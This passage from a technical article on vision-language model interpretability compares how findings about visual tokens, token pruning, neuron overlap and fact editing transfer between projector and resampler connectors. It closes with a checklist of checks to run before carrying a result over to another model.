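The resampler has the largest loss on one benchmark and the smallest on the other. To isolate the connector's effect, researchers would have to train a version with each connector, keeping the encoder, language model and training data the same, as *DeCo* did for other questions.

### Two projectors can differ as much as two types

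LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL both tie every visual token to a known part of the image, but several findings about one don't hold for the other. LLaVA's projector preserved about half of an image's nearest neighbours, while Qwen2.5-VL's patch merger preserved roughly a tenth. LLaVA-1.5 also has a large cluster of dead tokens that Qwen2.5-VL doesn't have.

Fan and colleagues suggest that newer encoders produce richer and less repetitive embeddings. Two other possible explanations are that Qwen2.5-VL's encoder was trained with the rest of the model, and that the model's merger joins four patches into one token, which could hide repetition among single patches. Nobody has separated these explanations, and none of them is about projectors in general.

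Qwen2.5-VL can still do without many of its tokens. *When Token Pruning is Worse than Random* (2025) estimates how much information each visual token contributes at a given layer and removes the least informative ones. On LLaVA-1.5, this could improve the results. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing between 25% and 87.5% of the tokens kept scores on MME, a general benchmark, close to or above the original, whichever layer the removal started from. On TextVQA, which requires reading, all four levels of removal beat the original only when removal started after layer 21. By that layer, the text tokens have had most of the network in which to take in visual information. Many tokens are therefore removable in both models, but the explanation that they are nearly identical in every image did not carry over from LLaVA-1.5 to Qwen2.5-VL.

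### What did carry over

Several results found with a projector also held with a resampler. These include the meanings of the sparse autoencoder's features and the two main results of Jiang and colleagues, who detected invented objects with the logit lens and removed them by editing the tokens.

Fu and colleagues found another similarity, which is that text-only and image questions had few top neurons in common in both InstructBLIP and LLaVA. In InstructBLIP, the top 50 neurons for a text-only question and for the same question about an image had an overlap of only 0.018. Naming the subject in the text as well as showing it made little difference, since the neurons for these two kinds of image question had an overlap of about 0.93. In Qwen-VL, the overlap between text-only and image questions was about 0.3, which is still a separation but a much weaker one than InstructBLIP's.

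The separation has a practical effect. FiNE, an existing method for changing a fact by editing selected neurons, worked better when the question included the image than when it was text alone:

| Model | New answer given, image and text | New answer given, text only |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 97.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen-VL | 92.3% | 79.8% |
| InstructBLIP | 86.5% | 68.3% |

The gap is in the same direction in all three models but is larger in the two with resamplers. The connector could be the cause, but three models are too few to tell. Ordinary fine-tuning left almost no gap in any of them, but it disturbed unrelated answers more.

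These findings concern whether information is present anywhere in the visual tokens, or what happens later in the language model. None depends on what a particular token represents. Findings that do, such as maps and regional deletions, mislead about the other connector. Exact numbers, such as a layer or a share of tokens, don't carry over reliably even from one projector to another.

### Similar scores don't mean similar tokens

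*MM1* found that the type of connector had little effect on benchmark scores. But benchmarks test only a model's answers, and very different tokens can lead to the same answers. Similar scores therefore don't show that the two connectors' tokens are alike, or that findings about one apply to the other.

Flamingo gives an exact example. Its language model uses a visual token x only through the products W_K x and W_V x, the key and the value. Let T be any invertible matrix. Replace every x with Tx, and replace the two matrices with W_K T⁻¹ and W_V T⁻¹. The new key is

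W_K T⁻¹ T x = W_K x

and the value is unchanged in the same way. The model gives exactly the same answer to every question. Yet T can stretch some directions and shrink others, so the tokens' nearest neighbours, lengths and cosine similarities can all be different. A benchmark can't detect any of this.

The connectors in *MM1* differ by more than a linear transformation, because one pools nearby patches and another uses learned queries that can attend anywhere in the image. Equal scores show that the language model could learn to use either kind of token for the tasks tested, but not that deleting the same numbered token, such as token 7, would have the same effect with both connectors.

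### Checks before transferring a result

1. Change one patch embedding at the connector's input and count the visual tokens that change. In LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL, it is one. In a query resampler, it is normally all of them, and any method that assigns a token to a place needs a replacement.
2. Run the same image with two different questions and compare the connector's outputs. If they differ, record the question with every measurement.
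3. Search for the best layer and strength of an edit again in the new model before concluding that the edit fails there.
4. After deleting tokens, test other objects in the image as well as the target, and compare with deleting the same number of random tokens.
5. Give the number of tokens that remain as well as the percentage removed. Half of 576 and half of 32 are very different budgets.
6. Add a third model that shares the connector type but not the rest, such as Qwen-VL alongside InstructBLIP. If the two disagree, the connector type is not enough to explain the result.
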